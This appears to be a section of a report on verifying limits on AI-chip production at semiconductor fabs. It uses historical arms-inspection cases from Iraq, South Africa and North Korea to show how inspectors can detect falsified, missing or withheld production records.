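| One tool's entries are all off by the same number of minutes | Wrong clock | The tool's alarms during an earthquake or power failure |
| Lots of every kind are missing before a certain date | Failed data migration | The last backup of the old database |
| A lifetime counter restarts near zero | Replaced controller | The vendor's report of the replacement |
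| Only the lithography tools have a surplus | Rework | Failed measurements and child lots |
| All kinds of tools have a surplus, but purchases of product-grade wafers are normal | Mislabelled or unlogged test wafers | Test results and the reclaim firm's invoices |
| All kinds of tools have a surplus, and the fab bought extra product-grade wafers | Hidden production | Packaging receipts and mask orders |
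| The missing lots are nearly all one product | Selective deletion | The customer's and mask maker's records |
| The log and counters agree, but the vendor's old readings contradict both | Altered log and counters | Monthly bills for laser pulses |

An accident should usually affect all products alike. Suppose an old backup contains ten lots that are missing from the current log, all of them AI chips, and the operator blames a data migration. If AI chips make up 20 percent of the fab's lots, the chance that ten lots lost at random would all be AI lots is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The operator might reply that it stored the AI lots in a separate file that was lost. The inspector can then check whether everything else in that file is missing too.

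### Testing the explanation

As with suppliers' figures, the inspector should get the operator's explanation in writing before revealing which records conflict with the log. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998) describes how Iraq fitted one explanation to the evidence. In August 1997, inspectors found pieces of missile warheads made for chemical or biological agents at a place Iraq had not declared as a destruction site. Iraq said a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later, it admitted that it had destroyed warheads there.

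A true explanation should also fit records that the inspector has not yet used. If the operator of the illustrative fab says test wafers account for its surplus passes, the inspector can ask the reclaim firm how many it cleaned. The counters and resist purchases are less useful at this stage, because the operator may have designed the explanation to match them.

In South Africa, for example, a discrepancy shrank when inspectors investigated it. South Africa agreed to nuclear inspections in September 1991, and the IAEA had to establish whether the country's declaration of nuclear material was complete. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the operator of a closed uranium enrichment plant first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient and also obtained the plant's accounts and its electricity use since 1980. The rules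 required only five years of records, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked records at random for overall consistency, then studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated.

The plant's balance of uranium-235, the isotope needed for weapons, showed an apparent discrepancy. The operator said that managers had put little value on depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, so the plant had no formal programme to control how staff measured it. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the inspectors made four more visits and rechecked the records, including those from shutdowns. This substantially reduced the discrepancy, although the agency did not publish its size. The inspectors also examined thousands of records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. The operator supplied technical reports,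 written over the plant's lifetime, on chemical losses that had affected output. The inspectors concluded that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's capacity.

The quantities were consistent, but South Africa had left out what the uranium was for. In March 1993, its president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and later abandoned them. It had melted down the uranium from the weapons and returned it to the civilian stock before the inspections began, so the weapons left no gap in the balance. In 1992, inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a weapon there, but it had dug two test shafts in the 1970s. A fab inspector could similarly confirm every wafer start without learning that some of the wafers held AI chips recorded under another name.

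### When a state falsifies every domestic record

A state that controls the fab, its suppliers, the electricity company and the tax office could order them all to falsify their records. The table shows what this would involve for one year of hidden production at the illustrative fab.

| Record | What the state must change | Copies that may be out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Execution log | 480,000 entries, and the times of many others to disguise 33,600 gaps | Old backups or lot lists held by foreign customers and auditors |
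| Lithography counters | 15 lifetime totals, each by 56,000 passes | Foreign vendors' service reports |
| Laser billing | 180 monthly counts | The vendor's accounts and its bank |
| Blank wafers | 48 deliveries of 250 | Foreign wafer makers and shippers |
| Photoresist | 1,680 litres, or 420 four-litre bottles | Foreign resist makers |
| Packaging | Receipts for 11,400 finished wafers and output of 205,000 processors | Foreign suppliers of memory for the same packages |
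| Electricity | Perhaps nothing, if the hidden lots ran evenly | None |

The volume of data is not much of an obstacle, because software can rewrite half a million entries. It is harder to coordinate the people and reach the copies abroad. Suppose 60 people at the fab, its suppliers and government offices have to know about the falsification, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

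1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45 percent in one year

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent in five years

If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent per year, the five-year figure falls to 26 percent. A state can lower it further by choosing loyal people, watching them, and telling each one only part of the plan. For example, a clerk who receives a corrected delivery list may not know why it changed.

Iraq's experience supports both sides of this argument. Butler concluded that senior officials had run a concealment programme for over four years without the inspectors detecting it. According to the United Nations, the inspectors later had to revise favourable conclusions that had generally rested on accepting Iraq's declarations at face value. The concealment began to fail in 1995, after the inspectors traced the missing growth media and Hussein Kamel left for Jordan.

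Old photographs also contradicted some of Iraq's stories. Iraq produced a document to show that 15 special warheads had arrived at a site called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them there the next day. Butler reported that an aerial photograph from 9 July showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. For a fab, a photograph could show that a building had no roof in a month when the log records chip production, though it could not reveal 5 percent more wafers inside.

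Earthquakes and foreign technicians' visits can expose false dates, but they seldom help an inspector count wafers. If a fab gets its wafers, chemicals, repairs, memory and packaging from domestic companies, a determined state could probably hide 5 percent of the fab's output from this kind of cross-check. The inspector would then have to give little weight to agreement among the records and rely on finding the chips or somebody who knows about them.

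### Records that were false from the first day

An operator might also have kept hidden lots out of the log from the beginning. The inspector then has no accurate backup and no accurate log from an earlier year to compare with the current log.

The operator would still have made the chips, so the inspector can look for two products of the same work that should match. The IAEA did this in North Korea, which declared in May 1992 that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency had no earlier version of the declaration for comparison, but it could sample the plutonium and the waste from the extraction.

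The plutonium and the waste did not match, and the agency's head compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The agency inferred from the waste that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, and from the plutonium that there was waste North Korea had not shown. Its analyses also indicated several extraction operations, not one. Searching for the missing waste was promising because extracting a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

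A fab inspector rarely has such samples, because the wafers have left the site and the cleaning chemicals have drained away. The nearest equivalent may be a finished chip whose lot number is missing from the log.

Anyone who falsifies a log also has to get around the fab's own procedures. Baker and colleagues interviewed someone with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people at a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. Software enforces the approvals for such a change, several people sign off, and engineers test the result. An operator that has hidden an AI chip from the start must therefore have kept these approvals in a separate system or told the staff to bypass them, and in either case some of the staff would remember it.

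### When the operator says the records are lost

Instead of forging records, the operator could say that the records no longer exist, an alternative that Reistad and colleagues raised. Whether this is a better strategy than forgery depends on the consequences of making that claim.

Iraq made this claim about the destruction of its weapons. After the Gulf War, it was supposed to give up its chemical weapons and long-range missiles under international supervision, but it declared only some of them and kept the rest. In March 1992, it told inspectors that it had secretly destroyed the undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991. Iraq later wrote, in a letter Butler quotes, that "no written and no visual records were kept".

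The inspectors tried to confirm the story from the remains. They estimated that Iraq should have melted down about 200 tonnes of missile parts and equipment, but could verify only 50 tonnes of metal ingots. Iraq then said that it had thrown some of the material into rivers and canals. It had also claimed to have destroyed certain launchers in July 1991, and had coached its staff to support this false date in interviews. It changed the date to October when aerial photographs showed no activity in July.

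Much of the basic claim was still true. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq could not prove this during the inspections, partly because it had destroyed the weapons in secret and partly because it had lied about so much else. Writing just after the invasion, Conetta (2003) calls it a fragile assumption in *Disarming Iraq* that Iraq could have produced complete and consistent records even if it had wanted to. He points out that the US Defense Department had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits.

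An inspector can account for missing records by widening the range of possible output. This alone would reward the operator for losing records, because the illustrative fab's hidden wafers are much harder to detect without the tool counters. An agreement could remove the reward by counting the upper end of the range against the fab's quota. Suppose the records show no surplus. With all four sources, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that hidden output was below about 65,000 processors a year. Without the counters, that limit would rise to about 230,000, so losing them would reduce the operator's remaining quota by 165,000 processors. If only the speed of the lithography tools limited the estimate, the upper end would be about 2.3 million.

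This rule is harsh on a fab that routinely deleted its data years before anyone proposed an agreement. It would also do little to deter a state that does not intend to respect its quota.

Another option is to treat the failure to provide records as a violation. In North Korea, the IAEA asked for more samples, operating records and explanations, and for access to two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. Officials briefly visited one building in September 1992 and saw a single storey. Satellite photographs taken during its construction had shown another storey below, which landscaping now hid. North Korea said the sites were military and refused further access. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the IAEA formally requested a special inspection in February 1993, and its board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April.

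The board based its finding on North Korea's refusal to provide the information and access that the agency needed, so it did not have to establish whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. North Korea (DPRK, 1995) called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication by the IAEA secretariat". It had already announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the board made its finding, and the finding did not get the inspectors into the sites.

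When North Korea handed over its 18,000 pages of plutonium records fifteen years later, the US government proposed that experts also see the originals and the information systems behind them, according to Reistad and colleagues. The IAEA (2022) reported that it had still been unable to verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete. Inspectors can confirm little from even a large archive if they cannot check it against the plant and the accounts of the people who ran it.

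The UN inspectors also put the burden of proof on the inspected state. In August 1998, Iraq demanded that the inspectors either show it still had banned weapons or declare that it had disarmed. They refused, arguing that Iraq controlled the most important information and that reversing the burden would create a high risk of serious error. This argument is good when an operator is hiding records, but it doesn't help an honest operator whose records are gone.

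An agreement could distinguish the two cases by date. If the fab destroys records after receiving a preservation order, that would be a violation, whatever the records contained. If it lost them earlier, the inspector would widen the range and begin a physical inspection. That could include reading the counters, copying the tools' disks, examining worn parts and stored scrap, and looking for the chips in data centres. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) suggests that stronger future monitoring can also compensate for some questions about the past that inspectors cannot resolve. At a fab, such monitoring would limit new hidden production but not reveal how many chips already exist.

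The inspector should also investigate the loss itself. Iraq said the factories in its missile programme had handed over all their documents for destruction by October 1991. In 1998, inspectors obtained a record of a February 1993 meeting at which one of these factories was still arranging to move papers to other sites and destroy some of them. It made an exception for commercial papers, which Butler describes as among the most useful to the inspectors. At a fab, a real disk failure should have led to a repair request, an order for a new disk and complaints from engineers who needed the data.

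These checks help explain why an operator might forge a log rather than claim to have lost it. A fab that claims to have lost its entire log invites a search, and customers who rely on the log to trace defects may not believe the claim. An edited log with 5 percent of the lots missing attracts less attention.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff may know things that nobody wrote down. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's personnel. In South Africa, inspectors reconstructed the history of the weapons programme from official documents and interviews with the main staff.

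The operator alone should not choose the witnesses. Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its entire chemical weapons programme, but UNMOVIC's own databases listed over 325 people who had done research or held responsible positions connected with production at one site alone. A fab inspector could build a similar list from vendors' service reports, training records and old staff directories. It should include people who have left the company, because they have less to fear from its managers.

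Coached witnesses can repeat a prepared story, so the inspector should ask about details they are unlikely to have prepared. Two technicians could separately describe which tools stopped during an earthquake, what was in them and who restarted them. Honest people will disagree about some of this after several years, so perfect agreement on small details may be more suspicious than a few contradictions. The inspector can also compare both accounts with the tools' alarm records.

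Whistleblowers come forward deliberately, so inspectors don't have to wait for someone to make a slip in an interview. Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging them with anonymous channels, financial rewards and regular meetings with inspectors, and letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence. Many of the illustrative fab's staff might still notice nothing wrong. A lithography technician would see each tool run for an extra 46 minutes a day and could easily mistake that for ordinary variation. The scheduler, the database administrator and the packaging manager are more likely to know that something is wrong.

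Scher and Thiergart think international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect a secret chip supply chain. Such a supply chain needs far more people than a 5 percent falsification inside a declared fab, so their conclusion does not necessarily apply to the falsification. Automation may also reduce the number of possible witnesses. A tip could come from someone with a grudge or a false memory, so the inspector should use it to decide which records to examine next.

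### Protecting trade secrets

Even an honest operator may refuse to release records that contain trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree beforehand on a narrow range of interview questions, and an inspector could limit requests for records in the same way. For the most sensitive records, nacicankaya suggests disclosing individual chip identifiers only to inspectors with clearance, and only when they need them.

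When a document is secret, inspectors can sometimes check the facts another way. South Africa withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities. The IAEA examined other records and analysed samples of the material, and found no evidence against South Africa's account of how it had used the imports. A fab that wants to hide a customer's name could let the inspector count the lots under a code, as long as a neutral body can match the code to the packaging firm's receipts.

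The IAEA also refused to accept secrecy as a reason to put a site entirely off limits. It told North Korea it was willing to discuss arrangements to reduce security concerns, provided they did not make the inspection less effective. If a fab rejects every such arrangement, the inspector should treat the withheld records as missing.

The inspectors' copies can become a risk too. Inspectors in South Africa recommended keeping the archive of weapons records for three months in case of further questions and then destroying it, because the designs could have helped someone else build a bomb. Fab inspectors could return or delete detailed process data once a dispute is over, but they should keep the wafer counts and the hashes of the files. If the dispute reopens, the operator can supply the files again and the inspectors can use the hashes to check that nobody has changed them.
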